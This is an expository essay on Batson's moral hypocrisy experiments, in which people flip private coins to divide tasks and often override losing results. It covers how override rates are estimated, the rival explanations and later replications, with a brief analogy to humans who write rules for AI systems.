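# Moral hypocrisy experiments: appearing moral without being moral, and what they predict about people who specify ethical AI

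## What moral hypocrisy means and how a private coin reveals it

In the standard experiment on moral hypocrisy, a person has to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task earns raffle tickets, and the other is dull and earns nothing. The person decides alone, and the stranger will never learn that anybody made a choice. The person may flip a coin in the room to decide fairly.

C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, and his colleagues introduced this task-assignment dilemma in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). The raffle task is the positive task, the dull one is the neutral task, and a private coin is one that someone flips with no apparent observer. Batson wanted to know why people act morally. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he noted that when a person does right with no reward or penalty in sight, philosophers and psychologists often assume the person wants to uphold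 a principle such as fairness. But a person who only wants to look fair would often act the same way, since being fair is usually the easiest way to look fair. The private coin helps distinguish these motives. Flipping it looks fair and requires no sacrifice. Being fair requires one only if the coin gives the other person the positive task, and someone who only wants to look fair can then ignore the result, apparently unobserved.

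Asking people about their motives would not settle the question. Batson explained why in his reply to critics of his 2016 book *What's Wrong with Morality?*, in the exchange that follows Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. He used the example of John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father to do everything in his power for his stepmother and half-sisters, then persuades himself to give them almost nothing. Dashwood honestly believes he has done right by them, but readers can tell from his actions that he has not.

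### What each motive predicts after a lost flip

Batson and Thompson distinguished three motives in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001). The best time to compare them is when someone loses the coin flip.

Moral integrity is the motivation to follow a moral principle one accepts, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Someone who flips the coin out of integrity does the dull task if they lose.

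In overpowered integrity, the person sincerely intends to abide by the coin, but they form that intention when the dull task is only a possibility. Once the coin assigns it to them, their wish to be fair is no longer strong enough to make them accept it, and they take the positive task.

Moral hypocrisy is the motivation to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral where possible. A person with this motive flips the coin so that they can say they used it, then takes the positive task even if they lose. Batson, Collins and Powell (2006) argued in *Doing Business After the Fall* that this motive can be profitable in business because it lets people win trust while they pursue their own gain.

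Someone who overrides a lost coin flip may be a hypocrite, or may have meant well until a moment before. The override alone isn't enough to tell which, so an experimenter needs a different choice that reveals what the person intended earlier. One option is to offer a binding coin, or another randomiser whose result the participant cannot change. Someone who sincerely wants a fair draw has little reason to mind it. A hypocrite does, because a binding coin gives the good task to the other person half the time and makes the hypocrite look no more moral than a private coin would. Lönnqvist and colleagues ran four studies with 320 people for *Moral hypocrisy* and found that participants would let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result.

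That result favours hypocrisy, but overpowered integrity could still explain it. A binding coin may make the cost vivid before the flip, so that a well-meaning person's resolve fails then rather than after losing. Some people may also flip a private coin hoping to win, with no plan for losing. Batson and Thompson reported evidence of both hypocrisy and overpowered integrity. In 2008, Batson wrote that he and his colleagues had found little integrity that survives the cost.

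### Two meanings of the word

Researchers use "hypocrisy" for two kinds of behaviour. The first is breaking a standard that one holds or claims to hold, as when someone says a coin flip is the fair way to decide and then ignores the result. The second is judging oneself more kindly than others for the same act, usually called a double standard.

Breaking a rule one professes and blaming others for breaking it often occur together. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) gives the case of a politician who condemns breaches of Covid-19 restrictions as selfish and then breaches them for his own benefit. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe hypocrisy as this kind of disconnect between a person's moral decisions and their moral judgements.

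But people can break a standard without having a double standard, and vice versa. A participant who loses the flip and takes the positive task has broken a standard without passing judgement on anyone. A man who finds other people's lateness rude and his own excusable has a double standard, but he hasn't gone back on his word if he never claimed that he had to be punctual. The distinction matters when comparing studies, because how people rate a stranger's cheating doesn't necessarily show whether they cheat themselves.

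It is safer to describe the behaviour than to use the technical labels, because two papers use them in opposite ways. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) calls the double standard "interpersonal" hypocrisy and saying one thing while doing another "intrapersonal". *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers* (2020) reverses the labels. Batson uses "moral hypocrisy" more narrowly to mean a motive, and treats a broken standard only as evidence of it.

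People can break their own standard only if they hold it, and the philosopher Maureen Sie, in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015), doubts that Batson's participants do. In the coin version, the experimenters tell participants that earlier participants thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance. Sie asks when anyone applies that principle in ordinary life. If two people kneel at the same instant to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground, each has an equal claim to it and grabbing it would be awkward. If one of them gets there first and sees the bracelet before the other arrives, offering to toss a coin for it would be kind, but hardly anyone thinks it is required. The participant who happens to be assigning the tasks, and who never meets the other person, is at least partly like the helper who got there first.

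If Sie is right, taking the positive task without flipping the coin may not be wrong, only less than admirable. Her objection is weaker against people who flip the coin and then disregard the result, because they chose that procedure when they were free not to use it. Sie grants that many participants later judge their own choice harshly, but she takes this to mean that people can be confused about what morality requires of them in an odd situation.

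### Looking moral to others and looking moral to oneself

Batson's definition doesn't specify the audience. It may be other people, in which case psychologists speak of impression management. Even a participant alone in a room may have an audience in mind, since the experimenter set up the study and will collect the answer. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, designed their online version of the dilemma with this audience in mind. Their participants were paid online workers, who depend on good approval ratings for future jobs. The researchers could see whether participants chose to use a randomiser, so they treated that choice as public behaviour and the report of how a self-prepared coin had landed as private.

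The audience may also be oneself. This is harder, because the person being deceived saw the coin. Batson and Collins (2011), in a chapter also called *Moral Hypocrisy*, argued that people who break a standard can enjoy all the benefits of feeling moral only if they deceive themselves as they act, and that excuses made afterwards are not enough. They could misperceive what they are doing, for instance by losing track of which side of the coin stood for which task, or they could avoid comparing the act with the standard. Batson and Collins concluded that the research supports avoidance but not misperception.

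Lönnqvist and colleagues interpret their own result differently. If people avoid a coin they cannot fudge, they seem to know why they want a coin, which looks more like managing others' impressions than deceiving themselves. The two motives may overlap, however. Dong and colleagues argue that doing a good deed in public also supports a person's good opinion of themselves.

How cynical the findings are depends partly on whether participants want to appear moral to others or to themselves. The philosopher Joshua May, in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017), points out that a person who cared nothing for fairness would have no reason to fiddle with the flip in private. They would just take the better task, and they wouldn't feel guilty, since guilt requires some concern for fairness. May concludes that wanting to appear moral to oneself already involves moral integrity, mixed with self-interest.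 He and Batson partly disagree about what "integrity" means. By Batson's definition, integrity has to hold even when it requires a sacrifice, and a participant who protects their self-image and keeps the raffle tickets has sacrificed nothing. May's argument does make it hard to claim that such people are indifferent to morality, although the stranger gets the dull task either way.

### How to infer cheating that nobody sees

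When the coin flip is truly private, the experimenter knows only who got which outcome, but can still estimate how much cheating took place because a fair coin has a known success rate.

Suppose a share *s* of the people who flip end up with the better outcome. About half of them will have won it. If every winner keeps the win, anything above half must come from people who lost and took the better outcome anyway. The share of losers who do this is the override rate; call it *r*. Then

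*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *r*

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*s* − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2*s* − 1.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people flip a coin and 70 end up with the better task. About 50 would have won it honestly, so about 20 of the 50 losers must have overridden the coin, an override rate of about 40%. This is different from the share of all flippers who cheated (about 20%) and the share of apparent wins that were false (20 out of 70, or about 29%).

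Published studies report all three figures. *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior* (2017) describes a coin-toss game with about 500 participants, 63.3% of whom reported the winning side. By the same arithmetic, an estimated 13.3% of all participants lied, about 21% of the reported wins were false, and 26.6% of participants were prepared to cheat if they lost. The last figure, the override rate, can be applied to everyone who flipped, because chance alone decides who loses and the losers should therefore resemble the winners.

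The override rate leaves out people who never flip, and in Batson's dilemma the coin is optional. Suppose 60 of 100 people assign themselves the positive task without flipping, and the other 40 flip and obey the coin. The override rate is zero, yet about 80 of the 100 get the positive task. The rate is a poor measure of fairness without the share of people who flipped.

The formula also holds only if every winner keeps the good task. If 5 of the 50 winners in the invented case gave it away, then 25 losers must have overridden the coin for 70 people to end up with the good task, and the true rate of overriding is 50%.

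The estimate is also uncertain because a fair coin does not always give exactly 50 wins in 100 flips. Anywhere from 40 to 60 is normal. If 60 people really won, only 10 of the 40 losers cheated, which is 25%. If 40 really won, 30 of the 60 losers did, which is 50%. So 40% is the middle of a wide range, even with 100 flippers. With ten flippers the estimate is much less reliable. Ten honest people will get seven or more wins about one time in six, and the formula would then put the override rate at 40% or higher when nobody had cheated. In Batson's first coin experiment, nine of ten flippers took the positive task. Honest flipping would produce that result only about once in a hundred tries, so somebody almost certainly cheated, but the resulting 80% override rate is only a rough estimate. *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution* (Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval,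 2018) gives a correction for this kind of sampling error, with upper and lower bounds on the share of people who lie.

Correction cannot show who cheated. In the invented case, any one of the 70 people with the better task is more likely to be honest than not. This helps the method work, because participants have no reason to fear that a lucky result will give them away. But a researcher who wants to know what sort of person cheats can only compare groups, or look for traits that go with reporting more wins than chance allows. Sie recounts that Batson's group avoided this problem in a later study by secretly watching participants flip the coin.

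The arithmetic also doesn't show why people override the coin. A person may have lied about the result, flipped again until it came out the way they wanted, decided what heads meant after seeing heads, or never tossed the coin. All of these raise *s* in the same way, but each fits a different account of self-deception. The rate also doesn't distinguish a planned override from one the person had not expected to commit.

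### Principals and specifications

People who write rules for AI systems can face a choice like this one. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and who gives it instructions, and a specification is the set of rules, goals or examples the principal uses to tell the system how to behave. A principal may write a fair rule and still want the result to favour them. Suppose a manager has an AI system draw up the weekend rota for a team that includes her, and instructs it to assign shifts by lot. Writing that rule is like choosing to flip the coin, because it looks fair and she has not yet had to give anything up. If the system then assigns her Sunday, she can accept the shift, run the draw again, or decide that the rule needs an exception for managers. The analogy is closest where she can quietly revise the specification after seeing what it produces, and weakest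 where the system acts without further approval from her, because the rule then works as a binding coin flip.

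## The original task-assignment experiments, 1997 to 2002

Batson and his colleagues needed a choice that participants would believe was real, where they had something to gain and no one seemed able to check up on them. They published the first version of the experiment in 1997. In papers from 1999 and 2002, they repeated it with changes to test whether something other than hypocrisy could explain the results.

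### What a participant went through

Participants did not know that the study was about morality. According to Sie, the experimenters said they were studying how reward relates to task performance, and that to test a side hypothesis, they needed the participant to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. The positive task was easy, and doing it adequately earned a raffle ticket with a chance to win 30 dollars on top of the payment for taking part.

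The other participant did not exist, so the researchers could have every participant choose. For a master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, Defever (2016) reused the original materials in consultation with Batson and described them in some detail. The instructions told participants that they had been randomly picked to assign the tasks, and they got a slip of paper to write down who would do which. In Batson's studies, participants then decided alone, behind a closed door.

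In the coin versions, the experimenters also supplied a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper and remarked that earlier participants had thought an equal chance fairest. This remark is a salient standard, a moral rule that researchers bring to the participant's attention before the choice. Participants did not have to follow it, and the instructions Defever used stressed that they could still assign the tasks however they liked.

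The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* classes the experiment as a modified dictator game. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Money can be split evenly, but here one person had to get the raffle ticket and the other the dull task. Unless participants gave the better task away, they could be fair only by giving both people an equal chance at it, which is why the coin mattered so much.

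Afterwards, an open question asked participants what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been. Participants also gave a morality rating, scoring how morally right their own decision was. Defever gives the wording as "Do you think the way you made the task assignment was morally right?", with answers from 1 ("Not at all") to 9 ("Yes, totally"). Because the question asked about the *way* participants made the assignment, someone who had flipped the coin and then disregarded it could have been rating either the flip or what they did after it.

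### The three studies of 1997

*In a Very Different Voice* covers three studies with 80 participants in all, all female undergraduates. Study 1 did not use a coin, and the experimenters did not mention morality. Of the 20 participants, 16 took the positive task, but only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. Sie reports that those who took it rated their own morality 4.4 on average, against 8.4 for those who gave it away. The gap is large, though the 8.4 must be slightly off, because only four people gave the task away and four whole-number ratings can average 8.25 or 8.5 but nothing in between.

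Study 1 showed that participants wanted the raffle tickets but did not think afterward that taking them had been the morally best choice. It could not reveal hypocrisy because participants had no way to appear fair without being fair.

In Study 2, the experimenters told 20 participants the fairest way to assign the tasks and gave them a coin to do it. Ten participants flipped the coin, and nine of them ended up with the positive task. So did nine of the ten who did not flip. In total, 18 of 20 took the better task, compared with 16 of 20 who had heard nothing about fairness. That difference is far too small to suggest that the coin made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped the partner either.

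The override rate of 80% comes from those nine successes in ten flips (2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8). About five of the ten should have lost, and about four of those five took the positive task regardless. (The 80% who took the positive task in Study 1 is a different quantity that happens to have the same value.)

Luck is a poor explanation. Ten fair flips have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and only 11 of them, about 1.1%, include nine or more wins.

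The share of people who overrode the coin is much less certain. Suppose that between three and seven of the ten really won, as happens in about 89% of such sets of flips, and that the one person who took the neutral task had lost. Then between 67% and 86% of the losers in that room overrode the coin. For people in general, ten flips give only a rough estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the override rate runs from about 11% to 99%. The result also doesn't mean that 90% of people cheat, because the 90% includes people who won the flip honestly.

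The remaining 40 women took part in Study 3, where the suggested fair method was to accept an assignment made by the experimenter, though each participant could replace it with her own. They were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the positive task. This version removed the ambiguity of a private coin flip, because participants had no result of their own to misread or misreport.

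Someone with moral integrity would accept the experimenter's assignment whether or not it favoured her, but the participants in Study 3 did not. This result fits hypocrisy, since a person can enjoy a favourable assignment and also feel that she got it fairly. It fits plain self-interest just as well, because a person who cared only about the raffle would accept every good assignment and reject every bad one, regardless of how it looked. Study 3 is therefore good evidence against widespread integrity but weak evidence about what motivated participants instead. Study 2 is better evidence of hypocrisy because half the participants flipped a coin they were free to ignore, yet most of the flippers got the better task, as the non-flippers did.

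All the 1997 participants were women, which may have affected the results. The 2002 studies also included men. Among Defever's 161 participants, about 69% of them female, women were more likely than men to take the positive task, but his statistical model fitted the data poorly, so this is weak evidence at most.

### A coin with labels

A participant who flips an ordinary coin without first deciding what heads will mean can see heads and then sincerely remember deciding that heads would give her the better task. If this happened in 1997, many of the participants who seemed to ignore the coin's result would have believed that it had given them the better task.

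In Study 1 of *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), Batson, Thompson and colleagues ruled out the possibility that participants had lost track of what each side of the coin stood for. They labelled the sides, so that one gave the positive task to the participant and the other gave it to the other person. Participants who flipped the coin still gave themselves the positive task more often than a fair flip would.

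The labelled-coin result and the mirror experiments in the same paper together support Batson's view that people deceive themselves by avoiding any comparison between their behaviour and their standards, not by misperceiving what they did. In the mirror experiments, participants who flipped the coin did behave fairly if the researchers had first stated the standard.

The labels rule out the explanation that people override the coin only because they have mixed up its sides. Some participants may still have mixed them up in 1997, when the coin had no labels. Labels also can't stop a participant who loses from deciding that the first toss was practice and flipping again. Because of problems like this, Defever set up a video camera that could catch repeated flips. One would also expect a persistent bias with a labelled coin if some participants lied without deceiving themselves.

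Labelling the coin removed the ambiguity from a fair procedure, but it did not make people follow the procedure when they could still ignore the result in private. This suggests to a principal who writes rules for an AI system that making the rules clear may not be enough.

### Rival explanations in 2002

By 2002 Batson's group had several findings that a critic might explain without hypocrisy, and they ran two more studies to test those explanations. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) began with the idea that participants falsified the coin flip because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds. On this view, a participant who loses the flip and takes the positive task anyway has not thought much about the fact that people are supposed to stick to the result, and would behave better if she did.

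The idea predicts that participants will falsify the flip less when the standard is more prominent. Study 1 found no support for this, which makes simple thoughtlessness a less likely cause of the 1997 results. But the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the explanation is false. The 1999 mirror experiments had also already shown that a stated standard can matter in combination with something else.

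Study 2 dealt with the people who had honestly won the coin flip. They posed a problem for two findings, the more important of which concerned the morality ratings.

### Did the honest winners raise the average?

In the 1997 coin study, people who took the positive task after flipping rated their own morality at 7.11 on average, while those who took it without flipping averaged 3.56. Batson's group found this striking because most of the flippers had probably ignored the coin, or would have if it had gone against them, yet on average they thought they had behaved quite well. The ratings seem to show the self-deception that Batson thought hypocrisy needs.

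Accounts differ on whether 7.11 is the average for everyone who flipped the coin or, as Sie reports, only for the flippers who ended up with the positive task. The arithmetic supports Sie's version. Ten whole-number ratings always average to a figure with at most one decimal place, but nine ratings that add up to 64 average 7.11, and nine that add up to 32 average 3.56. Both figures therefore fit the nine people in each group who took the positive task, and neither fits a group of ten.

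About five of those nine flippers should have won the positive task fairly, and they would naturally give themselves high marks. Their ratings could raise the group's average even if the flippers who overrode the coin thought as badly of themselves as the non-flippers did. In that case nobody would have deceived themselves, and the gap between 7.11 and 3.56 would only reflect the mix of honest people and cheats.

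The published averages are enough to show how far this can go. Suppose that five of the nine won honestly and every one of them gave the maximum rating of 9, while the four overriders rated themselves 3.56, just like the non-flippers. The average would be

(5 × 9 + 4 × 3.56) / 9 ≈ 6.6,

which is below 7.11. So if exactly five people won, the objection can't account for the whole gap, even on the most generous assumptions. With six honest winners the same calculation gives 7.2, and it can. Six or more wins in ten flips happen about 38% of the time. The 1997 data therefore make the objection look strained without excluding it, and it was reasonable to want an experiment that settled the matter.

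To find out whether honest winners accounted for the higher ratings, Batson, Thompson and Chen needed to know who had won the flip. In 2002 they used a coin with coloured labels and secretly watched participants through a tiny opening in the paper covering a small window into the room. This let them identify the people who lost the flip and took the positive task anyway. These people rated themselves 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for those who took the task without flipping, a difference Batson later described as significant. The researchers concluded that honest winners did not explain the higher ratings.

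This is a good answer to the strong form of the objection, because people who had certainly overridden the coin still rated their conduct higher than people who had never used it. But the gap was 1.67 points, against 3.55 in 1997. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that honest winners accounted for a good part of the original gap, perhaps half. The overriders' rating of 5.56 was also only a little above the middle of the scale, so they were less critical of their conduct than the people who never used the coin, but not especially proud of it.

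Defever's larger study makes the remaining gap between overriders and non-flippers look less reliable. Flippers as a whole again rated themselves well above non-flippers (7.05 against 4.96), much as in 1997. Among the 120 people who had given themselves the positive task, the honest winners averaged 7.71, the overriders 5.06 and the non-flippers 4.32. The winners rated themselves significantly higher than both other groups, but Defever reported no significant difference between the overriders and the non-flippers. The overriders were still 0.74 points ahead, about a third of a standard deviation, but this was less than half their lead in 2002.

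Flipping a coin and ignoring it probably leaves people feeling slightly better about themselves than taking the task outright does. Once the winners are separated from the rest, the results no longer support the stronger claim, suggested by the 7.11, that it leaves them feeling moral.

Even the modest claim has a weakness that none of these studies could remove, because participants chose for themselves whether to flip the coin. Those who flipped may generally think well of their own conduct, and might have rated themselves higher whatever they did. To test whether flipping itself raises the rating, researchers would have to make some participants flip and forbid others to, and then nobody would have chosen the fair method freely. The wording of the question adds to the difficulty. Someone who meant to be fair, flipped, and then gave way could truthfully say that the *way* she assigned the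 tasks was partly right. Her rating of 5 or 6 would then be an accurate description of overpowered integrity, without self-deception.

May's argument that the flippers had some moral integrity and Batson's argument for self-deception both rely on the overriders' higher ratings. If the difference is as small as Defever's figures suggest, both arguments would be weaker, though May could still point out that the participants bothered to flip the coin.

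Later researchers have solved the problem of honest winners more simply, by rigging the draw so that everyone loses. In the version used in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, participants who choose a random draw press a key, and the computer always assigns them mathematics problems instead of a picture-matching game. Anyone who then reports the picture game has certainly overridden the draw. The drawback is that a careful participant may suspect that the computer has recorded the draw, a worry that a coin flip would not raise.

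Batson's group had also measured participants' sense of personal moral responsibility, and the measures had failed to predict who acted morally. Honest winners could have hidden a real link. If responsible people flip the coin and half of them win the positive task, those winners look the same in the data as people who cheated. Batson, Thompson and Chen also found no support for this explanation, because the measures still failed to predict moral behaviour when the researchers knew who had truly won. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to select fair-minded people with a questionnaire, but again few participants lost the flip, so a weak link would be hard to detect among them.

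### Was taking the better task wrong?

All of this assumes that a participant who takes the positive task falls short of a standard she accepts. Sie doubts it, as the earlier example of the bracelet on the ground illustrates. She thinks people have a duty to share a piece of luck only when another person is plainly in the same position and both of them know it. In a variant where a large carton of cereal hides the bracelet from the second helper, the first may simply say "look what I found", unless the second helper is a close friend, in which case she should share it. Batson's participants had a similar excuse, since they couldn't see the other person and the instructions that Defever reproduces told them that chance had put them in charge.

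Participants' own answers make it hard to argue that they saw no moral difference between the options. Only one of the 20 women in Study 1 called taking the positive task moral, and those who took it gave themselves an average of 4.4 out of 9 for morality. Defever asked 161 participants a similar question. About 56% said that flipping the coin was the most moral method, and another 16% said it was giving the other person the positive task. Only two thought the most moral thing was to take the positive task oneself, although 63 had done so without flipping.

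But this reply proves less than it seems to. People asked for the *most* moral way to assign two tasks will naturally name the most admirable one, but may still think a less admirable choice is perfectly permissible. Most people would agree that giving a month's wages to charity is more moral than spending them on a coat, but few think buying the coat is wrong. Sie makes this point by distinguishing a moral principle in the strict sense, which people think everyone ought to follow and blame one another for breaking, from a looser ideal of exemplary conduct. A rating of 4.4 is also just a little below the midpoint of the scale, where one might expect someone to put a choice that was neither wicked nor especially good.

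Sie adds that the experimenters may have shaped the answers by asking about fairness, or by saying that others considered an equal chance the fairest method, because both implied that some rule of fairness applied. She cites research in which people predicted their own behaviour much better after being asked separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they would actually do. She suggests that if researchers had asked Batson's participants what they thought they would really do, they might have said frankly that they would take the positive task, which would have been unflattering but not hypocritical.

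The participants' statements answer half of her objection. They show that almost nobody thought taking the positive task was the best thing to do, and that those who gave it away felt much better about their choice than those who kept it. They don't show that the people who kept it thought they had wronged anyone. A more pointed question would help, such as whether the other person would have had grounds for complaint. Without such an answer, the 16 women in Study 1 and the nine who didn't flip the coin in Study 2 are poor examples of people breaking their own principles.

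The participants who flipped the coin are better examples of hypocrisy. Sie thinks people can be so drawn to the label "moral" that they go through the motions of following a principle they wouldn't accept on reflection, then deceive themselves about having followed it. On her account, the flippers' mistake was letting the experimenters persuade them that they needed to flip a coin at all. She and Batson agree on most of what happened, but disagree about whether the participants cared too little about fairness, or cared so much about being called moral that they flipped a coin for a task they could have kept with a clear conscience. The results from a few dozen coin flippers in the original studies aren't enough to settle this. Batson's group later changed the stakes in one variant by adding electric shocks, and in another changed what the other person would be told.

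## Later coin-flip experiments: how many override the coin, and why

Batson's first coin study had too few flippers to show how common cheating is. Other researchers have since given the task to schoolchildren, online workers and players of economic games, sometimes with hundreds of flippers. Their estimates of the override rate range from about a quarter to 100%.

### A coin flip for schoolchildren

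Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012; journal version 2014), in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, gave a version of the dilemma to 566 children aged 6 to 11 in ten schools around Treviso, Italy. Each child had to divide two prizes, a coloured highlighter pencil and an ordinary pencil, between themselves and another child. The child could take the prize they liked better, or go behind a screen, flip a coin once and write down the result. The experimenter saw which procedure the child chose but not how the coin landed.

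Older children were more likely to flip the coin (53.2% of 9- to 11-year-olds, against 36.9% of 6- to 8-year-olds), but the older flippers were no more honest. Among all flippers, 62.2% reported winning the highlighter, which puts the override rate at about 24%. The rate was about 21% for the younger group and 26% for the older one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The older children's greater use of the coin therefore did little for the other child. In both age groups, 89.5% of the children who didn't flip took the highlighter. Including those who flipped, about 79% of the younger children and 75% of the older ones got the better prize. If all the flippers had obeyed the coin, the figure for the older children would have been about 69%.

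The 24% estimate may be a little low. About one in ten of the children who chose directly took the plain pencil, perhaps out of generosity or because they liked it. If the children who won the flip gave up the highlighter equally often, about 35% of the losers must have overridden the coin to give the same total.

One of the paper's authors is Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist who denies accusations that she falsified data in several unrelated papers. Many Co-Authors is a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. Four of her five co-authors on this paper state there that she did not collect the data. Alex Shaw adds that Gino helped design the coin study and commented on the manuscript, while Natalia Montinari oversaw the sessions in spring 2011 and analysed the results. The co-authors' statements are not an independent check, but they remove the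 most obvious reason to discount the study.

### Dictators who never lost a flip

Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz adapted Batson's design for an economics laboratory, where participants played a dictator game and could flip a coin to divide the money. In the first of their studies, according to a seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute (2013), 26 of 64 dictators chose to flip the coin, and all 26 ended up with the allocation that favoured them.

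If all 26 dictators had flipped honestly, they would all have won about once in 67 million tries. About 13 should have lost, but none accepted a loss, so the estimated override rate is 100%. Even with a generous allowance for luck, the estimate stays at 74% or higher.

Dong and colleagues found much lower rates of overriding the coin among online workers who flipped their own coins. The better task took 5 minutes and the worse one 20, for the same pay. In their first study, 69 of 101 flippers gave themselves the short task, and in their third, which they had preregistered, 168 of 242 did. Their second study replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser that always assigned the long task, so overrides could be counted directly instead of estimated. Of the 233 people who went on to a task after using the randomiser, 205 started the short one.

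| Study | Participants | Flippers who took the better outcome | Override rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 566 children | 62.2% | 24% | 13–36% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 1 | 218 online workers | 69 of 101 | 37% | 18–55% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 3 | 607 online workers | 168 of 242 | 39% | 27–50% |
| Defever | 161 adults | about 70% | 41% | 20–60% |
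| *In a Very Different Voice*, Study 2 | 20 undergraduates | 9 of 10 | 80% | 11–99% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 2 | 326 online workers | 205 of 233, all losers | 88% | 83–92% |
| Lönnqvist and colleagues, Study 1 | 64 dictators | 26 of 26 | 100% | 74–100% |

The last column gives the range of override rates reasonably compatible with each result, given how many people flipped. Some ranges are approximate because they rely on flipper counts worked out from percentages.

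The four studies in which many people flipped an ordinary coin found override rates between 24% and 41%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Batson's 80% is much higher, but with only ten flippers it is compatible with all four. Lönnqvist's 100% and the 88% from Dong's randomiser are not, so chance in small samples cannot fully explain the differences.

### How these rates compare with other private reports

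Economists have studied a simpler version of the same temptation, in which participants don't choose whether to use a random device. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first roll. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students could roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair. This let anyone who wanted to cheat report a higher-paying number from a later roll.

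Since a 6 pays nothing, anyone who reports one is presumably telling the truth. One roll in six is a 6, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied the share of reported 6s by six and estimated that 39% of people were honest. About 20% lied as much as they could, by claiming a 5, and about another 20% lied but claimed less than the maximum. The researchers suggest these partial liars wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves or avoid looking greedy.

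A coin does not allow partial lying, so someone who would report a die roll of 1 as a 4 has to choose between the truth and the biggest available lie. Two people with the same mild inclination to cheat may therefore act differently, one overriding the coin and the other not. It's not obvious how many partial liars would override a coin.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, is the largest pooled comparison, covering 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. With a coin, an honest group wins half the time and a group that lies whenever it loses wins every time, so the share of the possible gain that people take equals the override rate. The average override rate is therefore about a quarter, almost exactly the rate among the Italian children.

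Toor, whose thesis tested several ways of reducing dishonesty, took ideas from a second meta-analysis, by Gerlach and colleagues (2019). It covers 565 experiments that used coin flips, die rolls, tests that participants mark themselves, and games in which one player can send another a false message. Gerlach's team found that dishonesty varied with the size of the reward, the harm to others, and the participants' age and gender, and they found signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty. A small study may be easier to publish if nearly everyone in it cheated, which is one reason to trust the lower rates in the table more than the two rates from the smallest groups of coin flippers.

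In Batson's task, unlike most of these, a lie takes something from another participant and not just from the research budget. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether this matters by giving a second person whatever part of the 5 francs the first did not claim. People lied only slightly less.

### Why the rates differ

In Shaw's study, 6-year-olds and 11-year-olds who flipped the coin were about equally likely to cheat. The children had the lowest override rate in the table, but they also had the smallest prize, a highlighter, and so less reason to lie.

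Higher stakes do not neatly explain the pattern either. Batson's participants overrode the coin for a ticket of little value in a 30-dollar raffle, and a smaller share of Dong's did so to save 15 minutes. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found the same mixture of honest people, partial liars and full liars when they tripled the payoffs. Lönnqvist's dictators divided real money, and people may treat that as a game to win in an economics laboratory, but comparing separate studies cannot establish this.

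In Dong's results, far more people ignored a computer's randomiser than ignored their own coin, even though the computer might well have recorded the result. One would expect the opposite, because people should cheat more when they feel less observed. Lying did increase slightly in a version of the die experiment where the researchers couldn't link a report to a person.

A better explanation may be that the randomiser was easier to use. 72.4% of participants used it, compared with 46.3% and 39.9% for the self-prepared coin. People who will get up and find a coin are probably more serious about fairness than people who will click a button, so an easier procedure would draw in more people who care less about fairness. Dong's team also told participants that they would have to start their assigned task manually, to make sure they realised they could cheat. The randomiser also only displayed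 a result, and suspicious participants might have doubted that it was random.

Lönnqvist's 100% applies only to the 26 dictators who flipped the coin, so it isn't the share of all dictators who cheat. The other 38 decided without a coin.

### Three explanations of an override

Researchers have offered three explanations for overriding the coin, and they differ mainly on what the person was thinking before the flip.

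People who plan the pretence flip the coin to look fair, already intending to ignore the result if they lose. We would expect them to use a private coin willingly, however much is at stake, and to avoid a coin whose result is binding.

If people cheat without admitting it to themselves, we would expect them to use a coin that leaves room for this self-deception and to think fairly well of themselves afterwards.

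On the change-of-mind explanation, people flip without planning to cheat and decide to ignore the coin only when they lose. Overpowered integrity is one version. Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, propose a less flattering one, in which people flip because they hope to get the better outcome without reproaching themselves, and look for excuses only if they lose. If either version is right, many people should be willing to accept a binding coin flip beforehand, when they might still win.

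These explanations can each be true of different people in the same experiment. They also overlap, since someone may half know before flipping that they won't accept losing. The experiments below can show which explanation is common in a particular setting, but not that the others never apply.

### Evidence that people want to look fair

Shaw's team ran two other experiments, each with 60 children aged 6 to 8, to test directly whether children care about an experimenter's opinion. In the open version, a child and an absent child each had two erasers, in plain sight. The experimenter then found one more and asked whether to give it to the child or throw it away. Sixteen of 20 children had it thrown away so that neither child would have more.

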